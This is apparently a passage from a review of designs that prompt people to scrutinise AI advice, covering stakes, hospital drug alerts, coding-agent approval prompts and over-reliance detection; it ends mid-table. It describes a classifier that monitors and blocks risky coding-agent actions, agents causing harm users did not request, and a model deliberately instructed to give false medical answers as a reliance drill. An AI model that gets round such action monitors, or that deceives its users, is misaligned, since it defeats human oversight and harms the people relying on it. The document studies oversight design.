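If people already take more care when more is at stake, prompting them to deliberate on important decisions helps less. The Claude conversations provide some evidence that they do. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share in which users took the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. But a contract needs more work than a personal note, so longer conversations don't necessarily mean that users were more careful.

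In the top tier, users reworked the output less and asked for explanations more often than in the tier below. Shao and colleagues describe this in their results as close scrutiny before relying on the output, but in their conclusion they worry that it may weaken human oversight where it matters most. The study did not measure whether Claude's answers were correct, so its data can't show which interpretation is right.

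A controlled experiment had less reassuring results. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms from a list. After a tutorial and some practice, each participant judged 40 pictures alone, then judged the same 40 in a different order with an AI's recommendations. The AI was correct on 28 pictures and wrong on 12.

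Johnson randomly assigned participants to low or raised stakes. The low-stakes group was told that the disease was mild and its treatment low-risk, and could earn a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The raised-stakes group was told that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive. They also saw a warning on the screen, and could earn a £4.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end. Johnson recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 52, with 24 in the low-stakes group and 28 in the raised-stakes group.

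He expected the raised-stakes group to be more accurate and to over-rely less. It was no more accurate and over-relied significantly more. Over-reliance here is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations for which the participant's final answer was also wrong, even if she had made the same mistake alone.

The two main measures of reliance counted only cases where the participant had first disagreed with the AI, and neither differed significantly between low and raised stakes. When participants had been wrong and the AI was right, the median participant switched to the right answer 61% of the time with low stakes and 67% with raised stakes (p = 0.51). When they had been right and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with raised stakes (p = 0.054). This second difference has the same reported effect size (0.27) as the significant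 difference in over-reliance, so it matters little that only one of them crossed the conventional threshold. Both are weak evidence that participants accepted more wrong advice under raised stakes.

The finding that the raised-stakes group deliberated longer is also weaker than it looks. Johnson reports a difference of 0.44 standard deviations as significant at the 5% level, but with groups of 24 and 28 people, a difference of that size would normally give a p-value of about 0.12.

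Johnson then examined whether taking longer over a case went with better decisions. In the low-stakes group it did, at least when the advice was wrong. For each standard deviation of extra time, the odds that a participant kept her right answer were about three times as high (odds ratio 3.09), though slower participants were also less likely to switch to right advice. In the model, raising the stakes multiplies the 3.09 by 0.32, which brings it to about 1, so extra time made no visible difference to whether people resisted wrong advice. Johnson's abstract makes a stronger claim than these estimates support, that participants increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer.

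Johnson suggests that participants who were unsure of their own judgment may have handed responsibility to the AI when they felt under pressure. If so, a banner reading "this is a high-stakes decision" could make doctors rely on the AI more, since the raised-stakes group saw a similar warning. The experiment can't isolate the warning's effect, because that group also had a larger bonus, a stricter target and a more frightening disease to consider. A doctor who knows how to check a diagnosis may also use extra time better than someone who learned the task that day. Still, a designer who uses stakes as a trigger would do well to give the user something to check, not just more time or a reminder of the stakes.

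The experiment can't show whether people notice the few important cases in a day of routine ones, because the stakes were the same for every picture a participant saw. Participants also rated the importance of the task, and the median rating was five out of five in both groups, so a trigger based on these ratings would have treated the two groups alike.

### Drug-interaction alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have much longer experience with triggering by severity. When a doctor prescribes a medicine, the ordering software checks it against the patient's other medicines and warns her if the combination may be harmful. These alerts contradict the doctor's own plan, whereas the prompts described so far make users question an aid's recommendation. But designers face much the same problem, because a doctor who sees too many alerts starts to ignore them, which researchers call alert fatigue.

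*Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes a system that sorts drug interaction alerts into three levels of severity, which Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, introduced in 2001. At level 1, for combinations that nobody should take, the doctor can't continue until she cancels one of the drugs. At level 2, she can keep both but has to give a reason. At level 3, the warning appears on the prescribing screen and requires no response. In a year at 31 primary care practices, the system produced 16,603 alerts, of which 73 were level 1, 3,770 level 2 and the rest level 3, so only 23% interrupted the doctor. Doctors accepted 46% of the level 2 alerts, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the levels made them more willing to do so.

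*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts from two academic hospitals over the same year. Both hospitals used the same service to detect interactions, but only one sorted its alerts into tiers by severity.

| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
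| Doctors accepted, all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Doctors accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Doctors accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

At the hospital with tiered alerts, doctors accepted 100% of the most severe ones because these were hard stops, which the software didn't let them override. This is a good reason to use a hard stop when a drug combination is never acceptable, but it isn't evidence that tiers made doctors pay more attention.

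The comparison for moderately severe alerts is more useful, since doctors could override those at both hospitals. According to Paterno's earlier account, doctors at the untiered hospital had to type a reason to override an alert, while the tiered system also let them choose one from a list. Doctors at the untiered hospital overrode more alerts even though doing so seems to have taken more effort, which counts against the idea that they were simply avoiding work. But the researchers did not assign doctors to systems at random, so the hospitals may have differed in their staff or patients. The tiered system also changed both the number and the form of the interruptions.

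A change within a single hospital produced a smaller effect. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before with the five months after. Among orders that produced a single alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that doctors accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

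The number of accepted alerts fell from 398 to 175, and some of the 223 lost acceptances may have been changes that patients needed. The rise in the acceptance rate may not mean that doctors paid more attention. The hospital couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, so doctors may have accepted severe alerts at the same rate all along. They didn't pay more attention to other warnings either, accepting 21.4% of drug-allergy alerts before the change and 17.9% after it.

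Even the alerts a system ranks as most severe can be mostly false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended something different in only 3.2%, which suggests that most of the overrides were reasonable. The false alarms arose partly because the software did not use patient-specific measurements, such as heart-rhythm readings.

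A severity label describes how bad the harm would be if it occurred, but not how likely it is in this patient or whether the doctor has already dealt with the danger. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, the reviewers judged that only one alert in eleven called for action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant to the patient, or someone was already managing the risk. If a hospital persuaded its doctors to accept every alert, many would cancel medicines their patients needed. The acceptance rates in the tiering studies therefore measure compliance, not whether decisions improved.

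### Approval prompts in coding agents

An AI coding agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user has to approve most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network before they run. This is close to uniform prompting. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

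In August 2026 Anthropic made a risk-based alternative the default on several of its plans. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run, allowing those it classifies as safe and blocking those it classifies as risky. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. High stakes therefore trigger a block first, and the user may never have to think about the action.

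The default rules, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists at length, depend on the same components of stakes as a doctor's decision.

| What raises the stakes | Allowed by default | Blocked by default |
|---|---|---|
| A larger loss | Editing files in the working folder | Mass deletion in cloud storage |
| Harder to undo | Ordinary pushes to the project's code repository | Forced pushes, which can overwrite its history |
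| Other people bear it | Deleting jobs the agent created in the session | Cluster commands that also affect other users' jobs |

The rules also cover cases where the classifier can't estimate the stakes. If the agent tries to delete a folder using a variable whose value the classifier can't see, the classifier blocks the command until the exact path is known. If it can't tell whether a code repository is public, it doesn't block for that reason alone and judges the content by the other rules. The rules are stricter where a mistake would be harder to reverse, though a leaked secret can be permanent too.

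Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, which may have made them less careful. Because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, the 89% is also hard to interpret without the rate at which the classifier blocked harmless commands, which Anthropic doesn't report.

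The company also had a model score the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from 0 for a fully reversible action on the user's own machine to 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users may choose manual approval because their work is riskier, which could explain some of the difference.

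OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a fixed boundary. It works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where routine actions need no approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends requests to cross the boundary to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user. The reviewer can approve low-risk actions and, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Actions inside the sandbox don't get this review, which reduces interruptions, but like other fixed categories, the boundary can miss harmful actions. For example, the agent might overwrite an afternoon's unsaved work in the project folder without needing to cross the boundary.

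For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review the agent's actions. The result from its own testers suggests that an ordinary approval prompt is a poor way to do this. Users respond differently to whole plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. Some of these rejections must reflect disagreement about how to do the work rather than concern about danger. But a plan gives the user reasons and steps to examine, whereas an approval prompt offers only a yes or no on a single command.

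## Detecting over-reliance and excessive trust

A system can also monitor its user and interrupt her when she seems to accept advice too readily. But over-reliance means following wrong advice, and the software can rarely determine which advice was wrong. If it could identify the feverish patient's illness as influenza, it wouldn't suggest dengue. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) point out in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* that measuring someone's true over-reliance requires knowing whether the AI was right on every question, which nobody knows outside a controlled setting.

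The system therefore has to rely on indirect signs, some about the user in general and others about the decision at hand. Evidence that a doctor is generally too trusting doesn't show which patients she is about to misdiagnose.

### Asking users how much they trust the AI

The most direct way to detect excessive trust is to ask users how much they trust the AI. In experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Participants worked through 30 problems each and rated their trust in the AI after every problem. The researchers grouped the problems on which participants initially disagreed with the AI by the last trust rating the participant had given. Participants switched to the AI's answer more often after higher ratings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 in three versions of the experiment. Over-reliance also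 rose with trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78). The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

These correlations overstate how useful trust ratings would be as a trigger. They compare averages over everyone who gave the same rating, so most of the variation between individual decisions cancels out. Even when the doctors' trust was high, they rejected 74% of the wrong diagnoses, so a high rating is weak evidence about the next decision. The averages also don't show whether one person relies on the AI more as her trust rises, or whether trusting people rely on it more than sceptical people do.

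A high rating may also be deserved. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* explains that researchers need independent evidence of a system's performance to judge whether someone's trust fits it. A doctor who gives nine out of ten to an aid that is right 95% of the time has not obviously made a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that high trust may matter less when the AI is much more accurate than the user. Raees and Papangelis add that a user may express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with her.

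Asking users to rate their trust also takes time. Okamura and Yamada (2020) argue in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* that self-reports are too intrusive for practical use. If each rating took five seconds, the doctor with 300 cases a month would spend 25 minutes a month on ratings, slightly longer than she would spend on 30-second prompts shown each time she was about to abandon her own answer. A single questionnaire at the end would be quicker, but Okamura (2020) warns in his dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, that such questionnaires sometimes misrepresent how much people trusted the system while using it.

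### Watching how users respond to advice

If the software records the doctor's first answer, it can count how often she switches to the aid's. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) used this measure in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, an online study in which laypeople judged whether each of 15 photographs of skin showed cancer. The AI was right about 12 of them. When participants disagreed with it, some switched to its answer much more often than others.

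But people switch for different reasons. Cao and colleagues found that participants' reliance varied with their first answer, and that they preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer. Someone who first answers "cancer" and rejects the AI's "benign" may be cautious about cancer without being sceptical of the AI.

The switch rate also doesn't measure how well the user chose which advice to accept. A colleague who accepted the aid's advice at random in 46 of the same 100 disagreements would have the doctor's switch rate, but would accept wrong advice about 18 times, compared with her ten.

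Response time has a similar problem. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the half of participants who over-relied more took an average of 26 to 36 seconds per question in the second half of the session, depending on the assistance they received. The other half took 42 to 46 seconds. Average response time therefore gives some information about a person's tendency to over-rely, but a single quick acceptance could come from a careless doctor or from one who recognises a textbook case of dengue. In Johnson's experiment with raised stakes, taking longer also made no visible difference to whether people resisted wrong advice.

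Researchers have also tried to measure reliance and trust from people's gaze, heart rate and brain activity. Okamura and Yamada note that these methods can follow changes in trust as they happen but usually need special equipment. Okamura adds that it is still unclear how such measurements relate to trust.

### Personality and background

The evidence that some people over-rely by temperament is weak and inconsistent. If they do, a questionnaire could identify such doctors on their first day. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, participants who over-relied more scored lower on need for cognition (p = 0.038) and openness to experience (p = 0.020). With 147 participants, these p-values correspond to correlations of only about 0.2.

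Neither trait was significantly related to over-reliance in their second experiment, which had 526 participants and identified over-reliers slightly differently. The significant traits in that experiment were agreeableness, neuroticism and actively open-minded thinking, meaning a willingness to consider different opinions. In the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the relationship with need for cognition was reversed, since the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more chose the AI's wrong ingredient more often.

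Swaroop and colleagues suspect that the tendency to over-rely depends on the task, the form of the advice and perhaps how willing someone is to engage that day. A questionnaire about stable traits would not measure any of these.

Background may also matter. In an exploratory analysis, Cao and colleagues found that participants' age and familiarity with statistics helped predict whether they switched. People who considered themselves familiar with statistics may have been more likely to adopt the AI's answer. The researchers propose considering demographics when designing personalised aids. But a rule that prompted people more often because of their age would treat careful and careless users of the same age alike, and employees might reasonably call it discrimination.

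### Inferring over-trust from the user's choices

Okamura and Yamada developed a method that avoids measuring trust directly. It applies when a person and an AI can both do a task and the person chooses which of them will do it. The method uses four probabilities:

- P_auto is the chance that the AI will succeed.
- P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto.
- P_man is the chance that the user would succeed without the AI.
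- P̂_man is the user's estimate of P_man.

The obvious definition of over-trust is that P_trust is greater than P_auto, but the software can't observe P_trust. Okamura and Yamada therefore say that a user over-trusts the AI when

P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto.

A user over-trusts the AI when she thinks it is better at the task than she is, but it is actually worse. The system can infer what she thinks from her decision to give the AI the task, so it only has to estimate which of the two is actually better. She under-trusts the AI when she thinks it is worse than she is, but it is actually better.

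The researchers tested the method with a simulated drone that flew over a road with 30 checkpoints. At each one, the participant either let the drone inspect the road for potholes or examined an image herself. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather and 50% reliable in bad weather. The researchers designed the images so that people would be right more than 75% of the time on average. They counted choosing the automatic inspection in bad weather as over-trust.

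When a participant over-trusted the drone, the system displayed a warning only if the participant had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Some of these warnings improved participants' choices, even though an indicator displayed the drone's reliability throughout. Okamura and Yamada argue that a trigger is necessary because over-trust can perpetuate itself. Someone who always leaves the work to the AI may never see the evidence that would change her mind.

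The main advantage of this method is that it requires knowing only whether the aid or its user performs better in the current conditions, not whether a particular piece of advice is wrong. For example, a hospital might find that its aid does worse than its doctors on patients with a fever during the influenza season.

In the drone experiment, the researchers controlled the AI's reliability and could assume how well people would do. A real system has to estimate both, and it may have few cases to use. If a doctor has correctly diagnosed 16 of 20 similar patients, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Those 20 cases are too few to show with any confidence that she is more accurate than an aid that is right 75% of the time.

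The definition of over-trust also covers people whose trust in the aid is accurate. Suppose the aid is right 70% of the time and a doctor knows this. She would be right 80% of the time on her own, but thinks she would be right only 60% of the time. If she follows the aid, the system will detect over-trust, even though her mistake is about her own accuracy. Seeing her own record might help her more than seeing arguments against the aid's diagnosis.

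A doctor who follows the aid to save effort would get the same label, even if she has estimated both probabilities correctly. The model in *When Thinking Pays Off* allows for this because it counts her effort as a downside. Okamura discusses adding expected utilities to his framework so that it could include considerations other than performance.

On the other hand, the definition sensibly excludes some exaggerated trust. If the doctor thinks the same aid is right 95% of the time but would be right only 60% of the time herself, she overestimates the aid but is still right to follow it. *Between map and maze*, which examines how publications on healthcare AI discuss trust, objects that words such as "overtrust" imply a universal standard for how much people should trust an AI system. Okamura and Yamada's definition partly answers this objection because its standard depends on the user's own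 ability, so two doctors can treat the same aid differently and both be right. But the definition is based only on performance, and a patient might have other reasons to distrust an aid, such as doubts about its fairness.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which decides whether to show the user information about the machine's confidence without diagnosing over-trust. The calibrator estimates how likely the user is to rely on the machine with and without that information, and uses these estimates to decide.

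### Estimating trust from past outcomes

People's trust in an AI tends to rise when its advice proves right and fall when it proves wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore asked whether a system could estimate a user's trust from their past interactions, without asking for ratings. They fitted five methods on 45 sessions of 30 problems each and tested them on another 30 sessions.

One method keeps a running score, τ, between −1 and 1. It starts at zero, and after each problem t the system calculates

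τ_t = r × (2a_t − 1) + (1 − r) × τ_(t−1).

Here a_t is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the first bracket is either 1 or −1. The number r determines how much the latest outcome counts. If r is 0.3 and the AI is right three times in a row, the score rises to 0.30, 0.51 and then 0.66. A wrong answer on the fourth problem lowers it to 0.16. A second version multiplies the new outcome by the AI's confidence, so a mistake made with high confidence lowers the score more than one made with low confidence.

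| What the method uses | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's unaided accuracy | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running score | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Running score weighted by AI confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression model of changes in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

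On the test sessions, the estimates correlated at 0.25 to 0.51 with users' reported trust, and even the best method accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The correlations were similar in the sessions used to fit the methods, so more data of the same kind would probably not help much.

The F1 scores measure how well each method identified moments of high or low trust. F1 combines two proportions: precision (P), the share of flagged moments that really were moments of high trust, and recall (R), the share of high-trust moments that the method flagged. The formula is

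F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

None of the five methods scored above 0.5 for either high or low trust, on a scale where a perfect detector scores 1. A score of 0.5 can mean that half of a method's alarms were wrong and that it missed half of the moments it was looking for. But if a third of all moments were high-trust ones, a program that flagged every moment would also score 0.5 without detecting anything.

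At least the first four of these methods ignore what users did with the advice. For example, two doctors who saw the same advice would have the same running score even if one accepted every diagnosis and the other rejected them all. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a system could learn from users' behaviour, and Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that more sophisticated features might do better.

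The methods also depend on feedback after every problem, which doctors often lack. Without it, a doctor's trust in the aid may still change, perhaps because the aid keeps agreeing with her. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin showing that people with limited feedback use rules of thumb, which can lead to over-reliance or under-reliance. A system that later obtained the true outcomes could then update its estimate of the doctor's trust using evidence she had never seen.

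### Showing users advice that the system knows is wrong

A probe question is a case with a known answer on which the system deliberately gives wrong advice. If the user follows that advice, this is direct evidence of over-reliance. The dangerous commands that Anthropic's researchers planted for their testers worked in much the same way.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose similar tests for workplaces in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. An investigator can edit the AI's answers by hand or give a language model hidden instructions to mislead the user. In one example, the researchers told GPT-4o mini to give a false but convincing answer to a medical question. It gave a narrowed valve as the cause of an unusual heart sound, when the correct answer was a hole between two chambers of the heart. Without the instructions, the model usually answered correctly.

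Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. Detecting it therefore requires some idea of how well the user would do without the AI. If a doctor misses an error that no doctor would have spotted, that doesn't show that she relies on the aid too much.

Swaroop and colleagues tested probes on 147 people who played doctors to sick aliens. During a 20-minute shift, participants used each alien's symptoms and a set of rules to choose a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the first ten minutes, every fourth question was a probe, starting with the third. The researchers counted an answer as over-reliance when it matched an AI recommendation that was not the best medicine. They split participants at the median over-reliance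 rate and called the higher half "overreliers".

Two probe questions were enough to put participants in the correct half with 92% accuracy, after about six minutes on average. Adding response times, how often participants followed the AI in general, or their personality scores did not improve accuracy. Easy probes worked better than hard ones. The researchers had expected this because most people may follow the AI on a hard question, whereas only those who over-rely would follow wrong advice on an easy one. Whether the AI's advice appeared before or after the participant's first answer made no significant difference.

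The 92% accuracy seems to come from the most successful of the four kinds of probe, an easy question with advice given after the first answer. Each participant saw only one kind, so the figure would rest on about 37 people. With so few people, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 79% and 97%, and a modest benefit from adding the other signals would be hard to detect.

The researchers calculated each person's over-reliance label from all the questions in the first ten minutes, including the probes used to predict it. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the result as a prediction of over-reliance on subsequent trials. Participants took eight minutes on average to reach their third probe, which was their 11th question, so they probably answered about 14 questions in ten minutes. Six or seven of these, including the three probes, would have come with poor advice. If so, two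 of the six or seven answers behind each label were also used to predict it. A better test would predict over-reliance on new questions, but Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work that found over-reliance fairly stable within a session.

The median split labels half of any group as overreliers, however careful or careless the group is. In a hospital where every doctor accepted between 1% and 3% of wrong advice, half of them would still get the label. Because the split only ranks people against their colleagues, it doesn't show whether anyone over-relies enough to need a prompt.

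Easy probes can also miss people who over-rely on the aid. A doctor may reject an obviously wrong diagnosis but accept a subtle error, which may be the kind she most needs help catching. Another limitation, which Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge, is that doctors would recognise a fake patient, whereas the study's participants did not know which questions were probes. A hospital could instead plant wrong advice about a real patient whose diagnosis it had already confirmed, but this raises more serious objections.

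### How many alarms would be false

Suppose that in 10% of the moments when a doctor uses the aid, she is about to follow wrong advice. A detector identifies 70% of those moments (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 80% of the others (its specificity). In 1,000 moments, it would produce these results:

| | About to follow wrong advice | Not about to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 70 | 180 | 250 |
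| No alarm | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 250 alarms (28%) are correct. The detector makes most of its mistakes on the 900 moments when nothing is wrong, because there are so many of them. Raising its sensitivity to 90% would increase the share of correct alarms only to 33%, but raising its specificity to 95% would increase it to 61%.

A detector whose alarms are mostly false may still be useful. Prompting the doctor at 250 random moments would catch 25 of the 100 errors, whereas this detector catches 70. Compared with prompting the doctor every time, it removes three quarters of the interruptions but misses 30 errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do and how much each needless prompt burdens the doctor.

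Over-reliance may also be rarer than this. The doctor with 300 cases a month switches to a wrong answer in ten of them, or about 3%. If the detector ran on every case, it would catch seven of the ten but raise 58 false alarms, so only 11% of its alarms would be correct. If it ran only when she was about to change her answer, it would judge 46 cases and still catch the same seven, but raise only about seven false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms would be correct. This optimistically assumes that the detector can tell right switches from wrong ones as well as it judges cases in general. But it suggests that designers should first narrow the cases using what the system can observe for certain, such as a change of answer, and only then apply a fallible detector.

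The same arithmetic applies to labels for people. Suppose a probe test correctly classifies 92% of over-reliers and 92% of everyone else. If half of the doctors are over-reliers, as a median split guarantees, 92% of the doctors the test flags are over-reliers. If only one doctor in ten has a serious problem, that figure falls to 56%, and nearly half of the flagged doctors are wrongly labeled.

### Objections to deliberately wrong advice

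The most serious objection to probes is that they could hurt someone. If a doctor believes a planted diagnosis, her patient may get the wrong treatment. Hunter and colleagues reply that an organisation should assess the risk in advance and use a probe on real work only if it can stop the probe before it does serious harm. A manager could keep probes out of emergencies, or doctors could suspend them when the risk seemed too high. Afterwards, investigators would have to check for any harm and correct it. In some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow probes only in a separate training environment.

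Precautions against harm from planted errors work best when there is a gap between the decision and its consequences. In one example, an AI drafts replies to patients' emails, and an investigator could hold back a reply that contained a planted error. There is no such gap when a doctor gives an injection straight after reading the advice. A training exercise would avoid the danger, but doctors may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

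Probes could also damage trust between employees and their employer. Hunter and colleagues compare them to the fake scam emails that many companies send to their staff, but accept that employees may become anxious if someone could trick them at any moment. The comparison is also imperfect because scam emails normally come from outsiders, while probes come from a tool that the employer has asked people to use. Probes also make that tool less accurate. If an aid is right 90% of the time and a hospital replaces one answer in 20 with a planted error, the aid's accuracy falls to 85.5%. A doctor who notices the extra errors has good reason to trust the aid less, so the test changes the trust it is supposed to measure.

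Hunter and colleagues recognise that users may over-correct by rejecting good advice, or turn to unmonitored AI systems outside the organisation. They recommend a debriefing after each test to explain what happened and why. This would correct the false information, but a doctor who had just accepted a convincing error might remember the embarrassment better than the explanation.

Staff can consent to probes without knowing which cases are probes. An employer could announce the practice in advance and explain who will see the results, but keep the timing secret. The announcement would probably make people somewhat more careful, so the results might understate their usual over-reliance. That seems acceptable if it avoids deceiving staff about the practice itself.

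There should also be limits on how the results are used. Hunter and colleagues suggest first warning users who fail, then training them if the problem continues. If false labels are as common as in the 92% test example, a hospital would have a much stronger case for using two failed probes to trigger a few extra prompts than for recording them in a doctor's personnel file.

### Objections to undisclosed profiling

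A system that estimates trust from ordinary behaviour doesn't need to show anyone wrong advice, but it can build a profile of the user without her knowledge, and someone could use that profile against her. In the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a chatbot steered people towards particular recommendations. A signal that a user was about to accept whatever the chatbot said next would clearly have been useful for this.

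Srinivasan and Thomason reject such uses and encourage designers to tell users that the assistant is modelling their trust. They say their system is meant to recognise when trust may be getting in the way of someone's reasoning, without forcing that person into a particular decision. But a designer with worse intentions could use the same estimate of trust, so users have to depend on rules about who may see it and how they may use it.

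The designer could tell a doctor which signals the system uses to estimate her trust, and why, without revealing the exact thresholds. She might use this knowledge to avoid the pauses. If high trust ratings triggered 30-second pauses, she could report lower ones, and if quick acceptances triggered them, she could wait a few seconds before clicking. But she could discover these patterns herself after a few weeks of use, even if the designer kept them secret. If the system also showed her its estimate, she could correct it when the system misclassified her familiarity with a disease as carelessness.

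## Rules that combine stakes, AI error and user behaviour

A system that has estimated the stakes and how readily its user accepts wrong advice needs a rule for combining the two. Prompting when both are high often works, but this rule leaves out how often the AI is wrong and how often the prompt itself causes a mistake.

### The expected cost of a prompt

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. For each order, a buyer at a small firm chooses between two suppliers, and an AI aid recommends one of them. If she picks the worse supplier, the firm loses the same amount whether she accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. The model has six quantities:

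- p is the chance that the advice is wrong.
- r is the chance that this buyer accepts the advice if it is wrong.
- d is the share of those errors that the prompt prevents.
- u is the chance that the prompt makes her reject right advice that she would otherwise have accepted.
- L is the loss from a wrong decision.
- c is the cost of interrupting her.

Without a prompt, she accepts wrong advice with probability p × r. The prompt prevents a share d of these errors, which saves L × p × r × d on average. But the advice is right with probability 1 − p, and the prompt then causes a new error with probability u, which costs L × (1 − p) × u on average. (She may also reject right advice without any prompt, but those errors happen either way and cancel out.) The firm should therefore prompt her when

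L × (p × r × d − (1 − p) × u) > c.

This extends the earlier condition for when a prompt improves accuracy. The gain in accuracy when the advice is wrong is now r × d, the loss when it is right is u, and L stands for money.

Suppose p is 0.1, r is 0.6, d is 0.3, u is 0.01 and c is $2 (one minute of her time at $120 an hour). In 1,000 orders, the aid is wrong on 100, and she accepts its advice on 60 of those. Prompting her every time prevents 18 of these errors but causes nine new ones among the other 900 orders. The firm pays $2,000 for a net reduction of nine errors, so the prompts are worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $222.

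If r is 0.2, she accepts wrong advice on only 20 orders. The prompts prevent six of these errors but still cause nine new ones. The bracketed term in the formula is now negative (−0.003), so the prompt is not justified however high the stakes are. On an order where a mistake would cost a million dollars, prompting her would lose the firm $3,000 on average, plus the cost of her time.

Even a very important decision doesn't always deserve a pause. L multiplies everything in the bracket, so higher stakes magnify both the benefit and the harm of a prompt. High stakes can make the user's lost minute unimportant, but a prompt that causes more errors than it prevents isn't useful, however high the stakes.

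A value of 0.01 for u may be too favourable to prompts. The 2021 experiment with photographs of meals implied a value of about 0.05, although it was too small to measure this reliably. With u at 0.05, the prompts would cause 45 new errors in 1,000 orders and could prevent only 30, even if the buyer accepted every piece of wrong advice. The value of d is also uncertain. The psychiatric experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite suggests that d may sometimes be close to zero, and if it is zero, a prompt could cause errors but not prevent any.

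The result for r = 0.2 also depends on the two kinds of error being equally costly. For the clerk whose aid marks invoices as safe to pay, they aren't. Paying a fraudulent invoice could ruin the firm, whereas holding back a genuine one might cost a $50 late fee. If L₁ is the loss from accepting wrong advice and L₂ the loss from rejecting right advice, the condition becomes

L₁ × p × r × d − L₂ × (1 − p) × u > c.

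With L₂ at $50 and r still at 0.2, the prompt is worthwhile once a fraud would cost more than about $408. High stakes can therefore justify prompting a sceptical user when rejecting correct advice does little harm. This is often not the case in medicine, where rejecting a correct diagnosis of meningitis can be as deadly as accepting an incorrect one of influenza.

### Five ways to combine stakes and trust

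Designers often use simple cut-offs instead of a formula. The hospital alerts sorted by severity depended only on stakes. Srinivasan and Thomason based one of their designs on trust alone, making users wait ten seconds before deciding whenever their last trust rating was above 8 out of 10.

To compare such rules, suppose the firm has three buyers who accept wrong advice 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. On a large order a mistake costs $5,000, and on a small one $50. The other numbers are as before. The formula gives the average value of a prompt in four cases:

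| Case | L | r | Value of a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large order, trusting buyer | $5,000 | 0.6 | +$43 |
| Large order, moderate buyer | $5,000 | 0.4 | +$13 |
| Large order, sceptical buyer | $5,000 | 0.2 | −$17 |
| Small order, trusting buyer | $50 | 0.6 | −$1.55 |

Five rules deal with these cases as follows. For simplicity, "trust" here means r, which a real system would have to infer from trust ratings or behaviour.

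| Rule | Prompts when | Mistakes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes alone | L is at least $1,000 | Prompts the sceptical buyer | $39 |
| Trust alone | r is at least 0.5 | Prompts on the small order, misses the moderate buyer | $41 |
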